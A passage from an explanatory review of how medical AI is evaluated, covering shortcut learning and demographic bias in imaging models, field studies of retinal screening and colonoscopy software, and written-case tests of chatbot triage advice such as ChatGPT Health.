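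To test whether the network would use such differences, the researchers retrained it on five sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital. In every set, 5% of patients had pneumonia, and only the split of those cases between the hospitals changed.

| Pneumonia rate, Mount Sinai / NIH | AUROC at those two hospitals | AUROC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|
| 9.9% / 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% / 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
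| 5% / 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% / 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% / 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The more strongly the hospital predicted the disease, the better the model appeared to do at the training hospitals and, generally, the worse it did elsewhere. This is stronger evidence of a shortcut than the original drop from 0.931 to 0.815, because the model scored no higher than 0.815 within either training hospital. The Indiana figures are imprecise, though, because only 39 of the X-rays there showed pneumonia. Models trained on a single hospital did not do significantly worse in Indiana than at that hospital.

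Testing a model at another hospital can't expose a shortcut that also works there. Doctors treat a collapsed lung by inserting a chest tube, so many X-rays labelled "collapsed lung" show a tube. Zech and colleagues warn that a model that has learned to look for tubes could pass external validation and still miss the untreated patients who most need a diagnosis. A sepsis model that responds to antibiotic orders similarly relies on a sign of treatment.

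### COVID-19 detectors

In 2020, several groups reported networks that could detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays with very high accuracy. Many of these groups had taken their positive images from one source and their negative images from another, so any difference between the sources predicted the disease perfectly. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) copied this approach by combining 408 X-rays of COVID-19 patients from publications and websites with 112,120 older X-rays from the NIH. They built a second dataset from hospitals in one region of Spain, expecting it to offer fewer shortcuts.

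DeGrave and colleagues found that models trained on either dataset had AUROCs above 0.99 on new images from the same sources, but only 0.70 to 0.76 on the other dataset. The same drop appeared with simpler networks, and when patients were counted as positive only if a radiologist had seen signs of COVID-19 on the X-ray. The second result made it unlikely that the drop was due to the two datasets defining the disease differently.

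The researchers then edited individual images. When they copied the marker that shows left or right from a positive X-ray onto a negative one, the model's estimate of the chance of COVID-19 rose from about one in a million to about 50%. The reverse swap lowered the estimate for the positive image only from nearly 100% to about 99%. Moving the shoulders in a negative image to the top corners, where they usually appeared in positive images, raised the odds several hundredfold, though the estimate stayed below 1%. Each edit changed the output more than nearly all of 1,000 random patches of the same size did. These single examples show that markers and posture can affect the output, but not how often they determine it.

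The networks also responded to cloudiness in the lungs, a real sign of the disease, but DeGrave and colleagues concluded that only a minority of the performance came from such signs. They noted that some of the remaining accuracy at new hospitals could come from shortcuts, because a network can recognise a patient's sex or the direction of the X-ray beam at any hospital.

Probably few patients were exposed to these models. The University of Washington's Allen School (2021), where the researchers worked, quoted DeGrave as saying that clinical use was "rare or nonexistent" because doctors usually diagnosed COVID-19 with a laboratory test. At least one of the models, COVID-Net, had reached several hospitals, but it was unclear whether they used it for care or only for research.

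Later work suggests that the task is much harder without the shortcut. Shenouda, Whitney and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of retraining and data partitions on the generalizability*, trained a COVID-19 model on patients from a single institution. Its AUROC was 0.76, falling to 0.67 on a second set of patients from the same institution. The underlying problem extends beyond hastily assembled pandemic data. *Understanding Dataset Bias in Medical Imaging* (2025) tested whether networks could identify the collection an X-ray came from and found recognisable differences even between large, carefully curated collections.

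### Underdiagnosis by race, sex, age and insurance

A model that does well on average can still miss more illness in some groups than in others. Seyyed-Kalantari, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs*, trained networks on three public collections, from Boston, Stanford and the NIH, and on all three combined (707,626 images from 129,819 patients). They concentrated on the label "no finding", which means that the X-ray shows none of the listed diseases. For each group g, they defined the underdiagnosis rate as

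$$P(\hat{Y} = 1 \mid Y = 0,\; G = g)$$

where Y is 1 if the recorded label is "no finding" and Ŷ is the model's answer. In words, it is the share of patients with a recorded disease whom the model wrongly clears.

In the Boston data, the only collection that recorded race and insurance, the model wrongly cleared Black and Hispanic patients, women, people under 20 and people on Medicaid more often. The rate was often higher still for patients in two of these groups, such as Hispanic women. The groups the model wrongly cleared more often were also the ones it wrongly called ill less often, so the researchers argued that random error could not explain the pattern. In the NIH data, men and people over 80 had the highest rates, but the figure for the over-80s was based on only 37 images labelled "no finding".

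Here too, the choice of measure affects which groups appear to do worse. Women and younger people tend to do better than men and older people when the measure is how often a "no finding" result is wrong, because fewer of them are ill. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues preferred their measure because a triage system that wrongly clears a sick patient would make that patient wait longer for a doctor.

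### Disease rates, labels or the model

Bernhardt, Jones and Glocker (2022), in *Potential sources of dataset bias complicate investigation of underdiagnosis*, replied that the study could not separate bias in the model from bias in the data.

One possible explanation for the different underdiagnosis rates is that the groups have different illnesses. In the Stanford data, 7% to 9% of X-rays of women over 40 were labelled "no finding", depending on race, compared with 14% to 21% for women under 40. A difference in how many people are ill need not change the underdiagnosis rate, but it usually comes with differences in age and in which diseases people have, and some diseases are harder to see. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues found that the patients their models missed were more likely to have a lung lesion and less likely to have fluid around the lungs. Applying one threshold to groups with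 different illnesses will tend to produce different error rates, even if the model analyses every X-ray in the same way.

The other part concerns the labels, which software had extracted from radiologists' reports. *CheXclusion* (2020), an earlier paper by Seyyed-Kalantari's group, had called them "silver" labels at best. Suppose 100 patients in a group are ill and their doctors missed the illness in 20 of them. A model that finds all 100 will appear to raise 20 false alarms, while a model that repeats the doctors' mistakes will appear perfect. When doctors underdiagnose a group, a test based on their reports can therefore rate an unfair model above a fair one.

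The same London group then tested the explanation based on patients in *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models* (Glocker, Jones and colleagues, 2023). They resampled the test images so that the racial groups were the same size and had similar ages and disease rates, then compared the results with those from the original images, using one threshold for everyone.

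| Measure and data | Original: Black / White | Matched: Black / White |
|---|---|---|
| Wrongly cleared, Stanford | 23% / 20% | 20% / 20% |
| Wrongly cleared, Boston | 25% / 19% | 21% / 20% |
| Fluid around the lungs detected, Stanford | 71% / 77% | 72% / 78% |
| Fluid around the lungs detected, Boston | 79% / 84% | 80% / 85% |

Matching removed most of the gap for "no finding" but left the gap in detecting fluid almost unchanged. Swapping the training data made little difference. In the Boston test images, the model wrongly cleared 25% of ill Black patients whether it was trained on Boston or Stanford X-rays. These results suggest that the make-up of the test group explains much of the original finding, but it doesn't explain why the models still missed more fluid in Black patients. Matching also couldn't reveal a bias in the labels, because the researchers used those labels to match the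 groups.

Glocker also worked part-time for two medical-imaging companies, though the models in dispute were academic ones.

When a model clears an ill patient, the patient is no better off if the error has a statistical cause. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues argue for equal underdiagnosis rates even when disease rates differ, and the matched results don't address this argument. The cause does determine the remedy, however. A developer can adjust thresholds or reweight the training data to deal with differences between patients, but if doctors have mislabelled one group more than another, someone has to read the images again.

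### Race in the image

More troublingly, models may recognise a patient's race and use it as a shortcut. Radiologists generally believe they cannot tell race from an X-ray. Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022), in *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, trained networks to predict patients' self-reported race. The AUROC was 0.91 to 0.99 on chest X-rays, 0.87 to 0.96 on chest CT scans and 0.81 on mammograms, and the models also worked at other hospitals.

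The researchers tried to find out how, but no single feature explained the result. Body-mass index alone gave an AUROC of 0.55, recorded diseases gave at most 0.61, and a combination of age, sex, disease and body build gave about 0.65. Removing the brightest pixels, which mainly show bone, hardly affected the predictions, and in most cases neither did cutting the image down to one-ninth of its area. Predictions remained better than chance on images of 4 × 4 pixels, and good on images filtered until no anatomy was visible.

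The finding may not apply to every kind of image. *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* (2022) found that networks could predict age and sex from heart ultrasound videos at different institutions. Predictions of race were less accurate, did not transfer well, and seemed to depend on other characteristics that differ between racial groups.

Gichoya and colleagues also reported that a network trained only to detect disease contains information about race. They froze such a network and trained a new final layer to predict race from its internal features. Glocker and colleagues argue that success in this test doesn't show that the diagnosis depends on race. If h is the list of features the network has calculated for an image, then

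$$\text{disease score} = w \cdot h, \qquad \text{race score} = v \cdot h$$

The test finds weights v that predict race from the features, but the diagnosis uses a separate set of weights, w. The two resulting scores can be unrelated even though both are computed from the same features. A network must contain information about race to use it, but finding that information in the features doesn't show that the diagnosis depends on it.

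*Drop the shortcuts* (2024) reported that augmentation, altering the training images so that a network can't rely on incidental details, made models fairer and also worse at detecting race. This result is consistent with race having acted as a shortcut. But augmentation affects many features at once, so the result can't show that losing the information about race caused the improvement in fairness. The evidence so far supports auditing a model that can detect race, but it doesn't establish why the model's error rates differ between groups.

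### Fairness at a second hospital

Developers can try to correct the gaps by penalising differences between groups during training, limiting how much the network encodes race, or setting a different threshold for each group. *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) examined how such models performed on new data, using six collections of chest X-rays from around the world and images of skin and eyes. A model corrected for fairness on data from one source could lose that fairness on data from another.

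An invented example shows one way this can happen. A model detects 90% of severe cases and 50% of mild ones. At the developer's hospital, three-quarters of group A's cases are severe but only a quarter of group B's are, so the model finds 80% of cases in A and 60% in B. The developer lowers the threshold for group B until the model finds 95% of its severe cases and 75% of its mild ones, which raises B's overall rate to 80%. At a second hospital, which buys the model, three-quarters of the cases in both groups are severe. The corrected model now finds 80% of cases in A and 90% in B, and probably raises more false alarms in B. The original model would have found 80% in both groups there, so a fairness audit at the developer's hospital can't replace one at the hospital that buys the model.

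Larger and more general models have not removed the problem. A vision-language foundation model learns from many images paired with text, such as X-rays and their reports, and can then look for many diseases without separate training for each. *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* (2025) tested one on chest X-rays and found larger gaps between demographic groups in its diagnoses than in radiologists' diagnoses. In the Boston data, the rate at which the model wrongly cleared ill women differed by around 20 percentage points between those over 80 and those aged 18 to 40. Bernhardt's objection applies strongly to that comparison, because illness at 85 is rarely the same as illness at 25. The comparison with radiologists is more informative, since it shows that the gaps were not simply due to some groups being harder for everyone to diagnose.

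### Skin images

In photographs of skin, the groups differ visibly in skin tone. Dermatologists often classify it with the Fitzpatrick scale, which runs from type I (very light skin that burns easily) to type VI (very dark skin). In *Equity and Generalizability of Artificial Intelligence for Skin-Lesion Diagnosis*, Tjiu and Lu (2025) pooled six studies that reported accuracy by skin tone and found an AUROC of 0.89 for types I to III and 0.82 for types IV to VI.

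Tjiu and Lu attribute the gap mainly to image collections that contain too few pictures of darker skin, which is plausible, but a pooled comparison can't establish it. They also found a lower AUROC for smartphone pictures (0.81) than in specialist clinics (0.90). Because they analysed skin tone and setting separately, the camera may account for some of the gap between skin tones if more of the pictures of darker skin came from phones. AUROC also doesn't measure how many cancers a model would miss in each group at the threshold a clinic would use.

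An experiment on outlining lesions isolates one step of the process. Fahad, Sadib and colleagues (2026), in *Responsible artificial intelligence in medical imaging*, describe work by Benčević and colleagues, who compared a network's outline of each lesion with a reference outline. They used the Dice score,

$$\text{Dice} = \frac{2\,|A \cap B|}{|A| + |B|}$$

where A and B are the two outlined areas. A perfect match scores 1. The average was 0.904 on light skin, 0.878 on medium skin and 0.744 on dark skin. A poor outline could mislead any later step that measures a lesion's size or border, but it doesn't always lead to a wrong diagnosis. Such comparisons are still uncommon, and only 3 of the 24 studies that Fahad and colleagues reviewed examined fairness.

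### Research models and products in use

These results may not apply directly to the software in radiology departments. Ojukwu, Mamah and colleagues (2026), in *Racial and Ethnic Disparities in the Diagnostic Performance of AI Systems*, set out to review imaging tools cleared by the FDA, and concluded that several studies had found worse performance for Black and Hispanic patients. But their 27 studies include Seyyed-Kalantari's research models, a study of waiting times in children's emergency care, a sepsis model that uses no images, and several general reviews. The collection gives researchers good reason to test cleared products by race, but it contains little evidence of how those products perform.

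*The Case for Local AI Development* (2026) discusses programs closer to actual use, which check chest X-rays for tuberculosis. It argues that systems developed elsewhere may work poorly for former miners in southern Africa, who may also have silicosis, a lung disease caused by dust. The argument rests partly on the general findings about shortcuts, which make a failure likely enough to test for but don't show how large it would be.

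Experiments on stored images identify causes well because researchers can hold almost everything else constant. Zech's team could move pneumonia cases from one hospital to another while keeping the overall rate the same, which nobody could do with real patients. But the same control removes much of what determines whether a patient is harmed. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues chose the threshold that maximised F1, which combines sensitivity and PPV, but a hospital might choose a lower or higher one. A radiologist might also read every X-ray the software had cleared and find the missed disease, or trust the software and look less carefully. Measuring those effects requires studies of software in use, such as the field study of retinal screening in Thailand and the randomised trials of mammography screening.

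## Field studies: what happened when image readers entered working clinics

Google's retinal software had done extremely well on stored images before any Thai clinic used it. It checks photographs of the back of the eye for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina's blood vessels that can cause blindness if not caught early. In 2016 it reached an AUROC of 0.991 on one set of photographs, according to Retinal Physician's *AI Screening for Diabetic Retinopathy* (2026). Ruamviboonsuk, Krause and colleagues (2019), in *Deep learning versus human graders for classifying diabetic retinopathy severity*, then tested it on 25,326 photographs from Thailand's national screening programme, all clear enough to grade. It missed fewer cases than the programme's human graders but raised slightly more false alarms. Brant, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Performance of a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy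 Algorithm in India*, list its sensitivity for moderate or worse disease as 96.9% and its specificity as 95.6%.

### Eleven clinics in Thailand

Thailand had about 4.5 million people with diabetes and 200 retinal specialists, and its health ministry wanted to screen 60% of those people every year, according to MIT Technology Review's *Google's medical AI was super accurate in a lab* (2020). Nurses photographed patients' eyes and sent the pictures to a specialist elsewhere. *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics* (Beede, Baylor and colleagues, 2020) found that nurses typically emailed normal-looking photographs in batches covering several weeks and got the results one or two weeks later. Most nurses felt able to tell whether an eye was diseased but not how badly. The deep learning system could in principle give a result in less than ten minutes, while the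 patient was still in the clinic.

The researchers visited 11 clinics in two provinces over eight months, watching nurses use the software and interviewing them. The software rejected more than a fifth of the photographs. Its designers had set it to reject any image below a certain quality so that it wouldn't grade an eye from an unclear photograph. But the nurses were photographing dozens of patients an hour, often in poor light. Patients with a rejected photograph had to see a specialist at another clinic on another day, which was hard for people who had no car or couldn't easily take time off work. Some nurses lost time retaking or editing rejected photographs that they believed showed healthy eyes.

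Slow internet connections caused further delays, because the software ran on remote servers and nurses had to upload every photograph. One nurse told the researchers that patients had been waiting since 6 a.m. and that the clinic had screened only ten of them in the first two hours.

The software also had advantages. Beede said one nurse, who had screened 1,000 patients on her own, was "unstoppable" with it. Several nurses hoped its results would help them convince doctors who dismissed their readings.

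Google staff led the study, so it isn't independent, but a company has little reason to exaggerate its product's faults. *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center* (Beede, 2020), written by the lead researcher, explains that partway through the study, eye specialists began to review rejected photographs alongside patients' medical records, instead of the clinic automatically referring all those patients. This spared some of them an unnecessary journey.

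### Accurate readings and unnecessary referrals

A larger study confirmed that the software read photographs well in working clinics. *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning* (Ruamviboonsuk, Nganthavee and colleagues, 2022) followed 7,651 patients at nine primary care sites between December 2018 and March 2020. Regional retina specialists checked every image as a safeguard, and a separate panel of specialists decided the correct diagnoses. The results below are for sight-threatening disease.

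| Measure | Software | Regional specialists |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 91.4% | 84.8% |
| Specificity | 95.4% | 95.5% |
| PPV | 79.2% | 75.6% |

The specialists missed about 15% of the patients with sight-threatening disease and the software missed about 9%, a statistically significant difference. Google and a Bangkok hospital paid for the study, which excluded anyone whose eyes the staff could not photograph.

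The clinics referred 2,412 people (31.5%), but that total combines people with diabetic eye disease, ungradable photographs or poor eyesight, so it doesn't show how many patients made an unnecessary journey. Retinal Physician reports that the software rejected between 8% and 39% of images in this study.

Rejected photographs can greatly increase unnecessary referrals without changing the reported accuracy. If u is the share of patients whose photographs the software rejects, and the clinic refers all of them, then

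$$\text{share of healthy patients referred} = u + (1-u)(1-\text{specificity})$$

Suppose the software rejects 21% of patients' photographs, equally often for sick and healthy people, and the clinic refers everyone whose photograph is rejected. If the software has a specificity of 95% and a sensitivity of 91% on the remaining photographs, the clinic will refer 25% of its healthy patients and 93% of its sick ones. If the software could read every photograph with the same accuracy, those figures would be 5% and 91%. Rejecting photographs therefore makes the service look slightly safer. But if only half of the patients with rejected photographs kept their appointments, and all the other referred patients did, just 82% of sick patients would see a specialist.

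Ungradable photographs also create work for specialists. If Thailand met its 60% target and clinics referred a fifth of patients for this reason, each of the country's 200 retinal specialists would have about 2,700 extra people to examine every year.

### Whose photographs the software rejects

The same software has screened more than 600,000 people in southern India, where patients are also referred if either eye is ungradable. Brant and colleagues, some of whom worked for Google or its sister company Verily, took a random sample of 4,537 photographs, one per patient. Among gradable photographs, the software had a sensitivity of 97.0% and a specificity of 96.4% for severe disease. These figures may somewhat overstate its accuracy, because the sample included only images on which all three graders reached a consensus.

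The software rejected 947 photographs (20.9%), while the ophthalmologists found 596 (13.1%) ungradable. At least 351 of the rejected photographs, or 37%, were clear enough for the doctors to read. The software detected retinopathy serious enough for referral in 674 photographs, fewer than it rejected. Not every rejection meant that the patient had to travel, since staff could take up to three photographs of each eye and then use drops to widen the pupil.

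The software rejected 32.5% of photographs from people over 60, compared with 14.9% from younger people. Brant and colleagues suggest this is because older patients more often have clouding inside the eye and pupils that don't open fully. An audit that compared sensitivity by age using only gradable photographs would miss this difference.

Hospitals could lower the quality threshold to reduce referrals, but the software would then assess photographs in which it is more likely to make mistakes. Having specialists review the rejected photographs, as the Thai study did, avoids that problem but takes up time the software was meant to save. Some other products exclude patients who don't have the required images. *Customizing AI‐based screening with real‐world data* (2025) compared two of them. One needs two photographs of each eye, which is a particular difficulty for people with only one eye,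 and missing images ruled out 7.8% of patients. The other accepts a single photograph, and missing images ruled out 5.7%.

### What a validation dataset leaves out

A validation dataset contains only saved photographs, and often only those a grader could read. It doesn't record how long patients queued or whether they could afford to travel to the next appointment. Even a complete log of rejected images would not have shown that the nurses were working in badly lit rooms or disagreed with some of the rejections. Beede and colleagues learned all this by being in the clinics, and could then suggest changes to both the software and the way staff used it.

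The 11 clinics were in two provinces and may not be typical of Thailand, let alone other countries. The patients had agreed to close observation and medical supervision, which may have changed how staff treated them. More importantly, the study had no comparison group of clinics that continued to email photographs to specialists. The old system had long delays and missed patients too, so we can't know from this study whether the software led to more or fewer people getting treatment in time.

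The larger study also lacked such a group. Yuan and Lee (2022), in *Artificial intelligence deployment in diabetic retinopathy*, call its suggested benefits, such as more patients following up on a referral, "implied but unproven". They add that even if the software works, patients who act on its result may find no specialist available. Some evidence suggests that immediate results help. In a randomised trial described by Retinal Physician, every young person offered AI screening on the spot completed an eye examination, compared with 22% of those referred to an eye-care provider. The trial did not measure whether this preserved sight, and it provides little evidence about places where treatment is scarce.

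### Doctors' skill without the software

Field studies can also detect changes in the people who use a tool. In the care-management programme, human review barely corrected the score's choices. Researchers have asked whether doctors who use colonoscopy software become worse at working without it. The software marks possible polyps on live video from inside the bowel. Doctors measure their performance by the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which they find at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer.

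*Augmentation or erosion?* (2026) describes a study by Budzyń and colleagues (2025), who compared this rate at four Polish centres in the three months before and the three months after the centres introduced the software. They counted only colonoscopies that doctors performed without AI. The 19 doctors, all experienced, found adenomas in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%) before and 145 of 648 (22.4%) afterwards. The drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5) is unlikely to be due to chance alone.

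The drop in detection could also have causes other than chance or a loss of skill. Patients examined without AI after its introduction may have been less likely to have adenomas than those examined before. The researchers adjusted for some differences and still found lower odds of detection (odds ratio 0.69), but a before-and-after comparison can't rule out differences they didn't record. The season or other changes at the centres might also have contributed, as might a heavier workload if it left doctors less time for each examination.

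Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, tested the effect in Norway by removing the software after doctors had used it. Thirteen doctors performed 5,013 colonoscopies in three successive phases. The researchers counted examinations in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 mm. They used this measure in place of the adenoma rate because it doesn't require a laboratory result.

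| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After its removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Less experienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group did significantly worse after the software was gone than before it arrived. For experienced doctors, the odds ratio was 0.93 (95% confidence interval 0.76 to 1.12). The interval excludes a drop as large as the Polish estimate of 0.69, but not a smaller one. For the others, ordinary improvement could have hidden a loss of skill, because on average they reached the last phase about two years after their first colonoscopy in the study. Three of them also performed 25 or fewer colonoscopies in that phase.

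Both studies may be right. As Pedersen and colleagues point out, the Polish doctors were still using AI for some patients when the researchers measured their work without it, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Relying on the software might make doctors less attentive on the days they work without it, and the effect might fade once they give it up. If so, the risk is greatest when a hospital has the software in only some rooms, or when the software fails.

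Other results are less worrying. Pedersen and colleagues cite a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues in which detection without AI did not decline after the software was introduced, although the doctors may have improved with experience. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, reported that trainees who had learned with AI performed better later, but the study included only six doctors. The Polish finding is a good reason for hospitals to monitor unassisted detection, but it does not establish that AI causes a lasting loss of skill.

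### Who benefits from tools in use

In *Characterizing patients who benefit from mature medical AI models*, Chen, Li and Lin (2026) looked for a wider pattern in 171 studies of AI tools that had regulatory approval or were already in clinical use. The studies covered 209,772 patients and compared AI's accuracy with clinicians' on the same cases.

| Where researchers tested the tool | AI | Clinicians |
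|---|---|---|
| Same country or city as its development | 82.9% | 77.3% |
| A different country or city | 74.1% | 76.3% |

The AI's advantage disappeared outside the setting where its developers built it. Clinicians' accuracy was about the same in both rows, so most of the change came from the AI. This fits the experiments on X-ray models, which often did worse at new hospitals. But the two rows come from different studies, with different diseases and tools, so the new setting may not explain the whole difference.

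The review's evidence on who benefits is weaker. Of the patient groups studied, 95.1% came from high-income or upper-middle-income countries, and none came from low-income ones. These figures show where researchers publish studies, which is only a rough guide to where patients receive care involving AI. When a study didn't report race, the reviewers inferred it from the country, so the racial comparisons partly compare countries. They also excluded 339 of the 510 eligible studies because of incomplete information on patients or performance. The review measured accuracy, not whether patients became healthier.

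Chen and colleagues' figures don't establish their conclusion that AI matches clinicians in underrepresented groups even where it no longer outperforms them. In lower-middle-income countries, AI was right 76.7% of the time and clinicians 82.2%. The difference was not statistically significant, but it comes from about eight studies, too few to rule out a serious disadvantage for AI. The gap of 5.5 percentage points is larger than AI's overall lead of 3.9 points across all 171 studies.

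## Written-case tests of language models that give health advice

People usually ask a chatbot about their symptoms at home, where researchers can't observe them the way Beede's team observed nurses in Thailand. Most evidence on these tools therefore comes from written cases, or vignettes. Researchers describe an imaginary patient, ask doctors to agree on the right advice, and compare the model's advice with theirs.

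### What a written case can isolate

To find out what influences the advice, researchers change one feature of a case, such as the patient's race, income or a relative's opinion, and leave the rest alone. Let A(c, z) be 1 if the model's advice on case c is not urgent enough and 0 otherwise, with the feature present (z = 1) or absent (z = 0). Over n cases, the effect of the feature is

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[A(c_i, 1) - A(c_i, 0)\right]$$

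Hospital records can't show how the same patient would have been treated with a different race or income. Testers can give a model two versions of a written case in separate conversations, changing only the patient's race or income, so hidden differences between patients can't explain a difference in the answers. The answers could still differ by chance, because a model may answer the same question differently the second time.

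A written-case test doesn't measure harm to patients, which also depends on how many people with the condition consult a chatbot, what they tell it, whether they follow its advice, and whether any resulting delay in care injures them. Whoever writes the case has also already decided which symptoms are worth mentioning.

### ChatGPT Health in January 2026

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, its health service for the public, on 7 January 2026. It had developed the service alongside HealthBench, its own set of health tests, which includes emergency triage (deciding how urgently someone needs care). In *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) independently tested the service from 9 to 11 January, when it was running the model gpt-5-mini thinking.

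The test used 30 scenarios, each written in two versions. One gave only symptoms and history, and the other added measurements such as laboratory results. Each of these 60 cases was then varied by the patient's race, the patient's sex, whether a friend or relative had commented on the symptoms, and whether a barrier such as lack of insurance made it hard to get care. Each of these four features had two settings, which made 16 combinations per case and 960 responses in total. Each response had to give one of four recommendations: monitor at home, see a doctor within weeks, see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours, or go to the emergency department now.

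For half of the cases, three doctors agreed that only one urgency level was correct. ChatGPT Health chose that level in 93% of responses when the patient needed a doctor within weeks and 77% when the patient needed one within 24 to 48 hours. It was right in only 35% of responses about patients who could stay at home and 48% of those about emergencies. The other 52% of emergency responses under-triaged the patient, meaning they advised less urgent care than the patient needed.

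ChatGPT Health sent none of the low-risk patients to an emergency department and mostly suggested a scheduled appointment. Digital Health's *ChatGPT Health fails to flag over 50% of medical emergencies* (2026) incorrectly reported that it told 64.8% of them to seek immediate care.

The 52% is 33 of 64 responses to four written cases. Each case described either an asthma attack that an inhaler had not fully relieved or diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood caused by a lack of insulin. The supplement to *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* gives the results for each illness, and for four textbook emergencies that the researchers tested separately.

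| Emergency | Under-triaged, with measurements | Under-triaged, symptoms only |
|---|---|---|
| Asthma attack | 13 of 16 | 15 of 16 |
| Diabetic ketoacidosis | 5 of 16 | 0 of 16 |
| Stroke, severe allergic reaction, meningitis and a torn aorta | 0 of 64 | 0 of 64 |

Including the textbook emergencies would lower the rate to 33 of 192, or 17%. Neither figure estimates how often the product fails its users, because the researchers chose the illnesses. The asthma result is still worrying. One explanation included the patient's slightly raised carbon dioxide, an early sign of inadequate breathing, but the product advised waiting, partly because the patient could speak in full sentences.

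In the 30 cases where doctors accepted either of two levels, the share of responses in which the advice changed rose from 3.3% to 13.3% with a comment from a friend or relative. Nearly all the changed advice stayed within the acceptable range.

Ramaswamy and colleagues found no significant effect of race or sex. In cases that needed care within 48 hours, the product's responses under-triaged Black patients 17.0% of the time and White patients 14.3% of the time. The data are compatible with anything from about 8 percentage points less under-triage for Black patients to 14 points more. The prompts mentioned race only when the patient was Black, so the study compared Black patients with patients whose race was not stated.

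The test had little chance of detecting a racial difference. The product nearly always under-triaged the asthma patient and never under-triaged the ketoacidosis patient when the case gave no measurements, so race could hardly change either result. When the ketoacidosis case included laboratory results, the product under-triaged a Black patient in 4 of 8 responses and a White patient in 1 of 8. Those three extra responses are the entire difference between the groups and could easily be due to chance. Ranji wrote in *Analyzing New Research on LLMs and Patient Triage* that the model did not show the biases found in other studies, but these results are not enough to support that claim.

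The design worked better as a test of a safeguard for people with suicidal thoughts, a banner linking to a crisis line. For one patient who had a method in mind, the banner appeared in all 16 responses when the case gave no laboratory results, but in none of the 16 when it included normal results. The results were irrelevant to the danger, so they should not have affected whether the banner appeared.

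The researchers also described the banner as inverted relative to risk, but the evidence for this is weaker. Across seven scenarios, it appeared in 17% of responses about patients with a method in mind, 24% for those with active suicidal thoughts but no method, and 6% for those with passive thoughts. All the banners in the second group came from one of its three scenarios, so "erratic" seems a fairer description.

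### OpenAI's reply and a retest of the cases

OpenAI said the study didn't reflect how people typically use ChatGPT Health, which it designed for people to ask follow-up questions and give more context (Advisory Board, 2026). Ramaswamy and colleagues allowed only one message in their test and told the model to choose a level even if it would normally ask for more information. They consider the test lenient, though, because real users leave out symptoms that the written cases state clearly.

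In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) tested how much the format mattered by giving the 60 cases to six newer models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. They used only the version of each case in which the patient was a White man, with no comment from others and no obstacle to care. They presented the cases in the original wording and in a patient's own style, and asked for either a single letter or an ordinary written answer. Two language models then assigned each written answer to one of the four levels.

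| Wording of the case | Form of answer | Correct, all 60 cases | Under-triaged, four emergency cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Letter, explanation and confidence | 81.8% | 17% |
| Original | Written answer | 80.6% | 35% |
| Patient's style | Written answer | 78.7% | 50% |
| Patient's style | Letter only | 84.4% | 21% |

Written answers made the models look worse on emergencies. Every under-triaged written answer was scored as "within 24 to 48 hours", although the models had usually told the patient to get care the same day. When a ketoacidosis case gave no measurements, they typically advised checking blood sugar and ketones at once, and going to the emergency department if the readings were high or the patient couldn't test. The scoring rules counted only the main recommendation.

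This gives OpenAI's reply some support. About 60% of the written answers made the urgency depend on something the patient had to check or report, and 37% asked a question. A test that ends after one message can't show whether the next answer would have told the patient to go to hospital in time. But nobody has shown that it would have, and a frightened patient might remember "get seen today" and forget the conditions.

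The retest also raised doubts about the answer key, because a physician who reviewed a sample of the responses didn't agree that the asthma attack required an emergency department. Leaving out the asthma case without measurements would reduce ChatGPT Health's under-triage rate from 52% to 38% (18 of 48), and leaving out both asthma cases would reduce it to 16% (5 of 32). Leaving out the case with measurements seems harder to justify, because the newer models chose the emergency department in all 12 of their letter answers to the original prompt.

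Fraile Navarro and colleagues conclude that the 52% is not a stable property of current models, and their results support this. They couldn't test ChatGPT Health because it wasn't available in Australia, so their results don't rule out a problem with it. Each format also produced a new response, so their design can't fully separate a change in the advice from a change in how it was scored.

### Other tests in 2026

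Newer models still under-triage some cases. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, a blinded benchmarking study of questions about breathing problems, included 50 high-risk responses from each of three models. It found under-triage in 4 of ChatGPT-5.5's responses (8%), 8 of Gemini 3.5 Flash's (16%) and 11 of Grok 4.1's (22%). These rates are well below 52%, but the cases were different, so the gap doesn't show how much the technology has improved.

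Users can't rely on a model's stated confidence to spot its errors. In *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026), about 96% of the available confidence ratings were high, including the ratings for all 23 emergencies that the chatbots under-triaged.

The size of an error matters as well as its frequency. *Beyond Acuity Accuracy* (2026) compared two AI triage tools, PLT and rPLT, on 10,030 emergency encounters, using a scale from 1 (most urgent) to 5 (least urgent). PLT under-triaged 67% of the level 1 patients, but nearly always by one level, which would still leave them near the front of the queue. rPLT under-triaged 85% of them and placed 45% at levels 3 to 5.

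### How social labels change the advice

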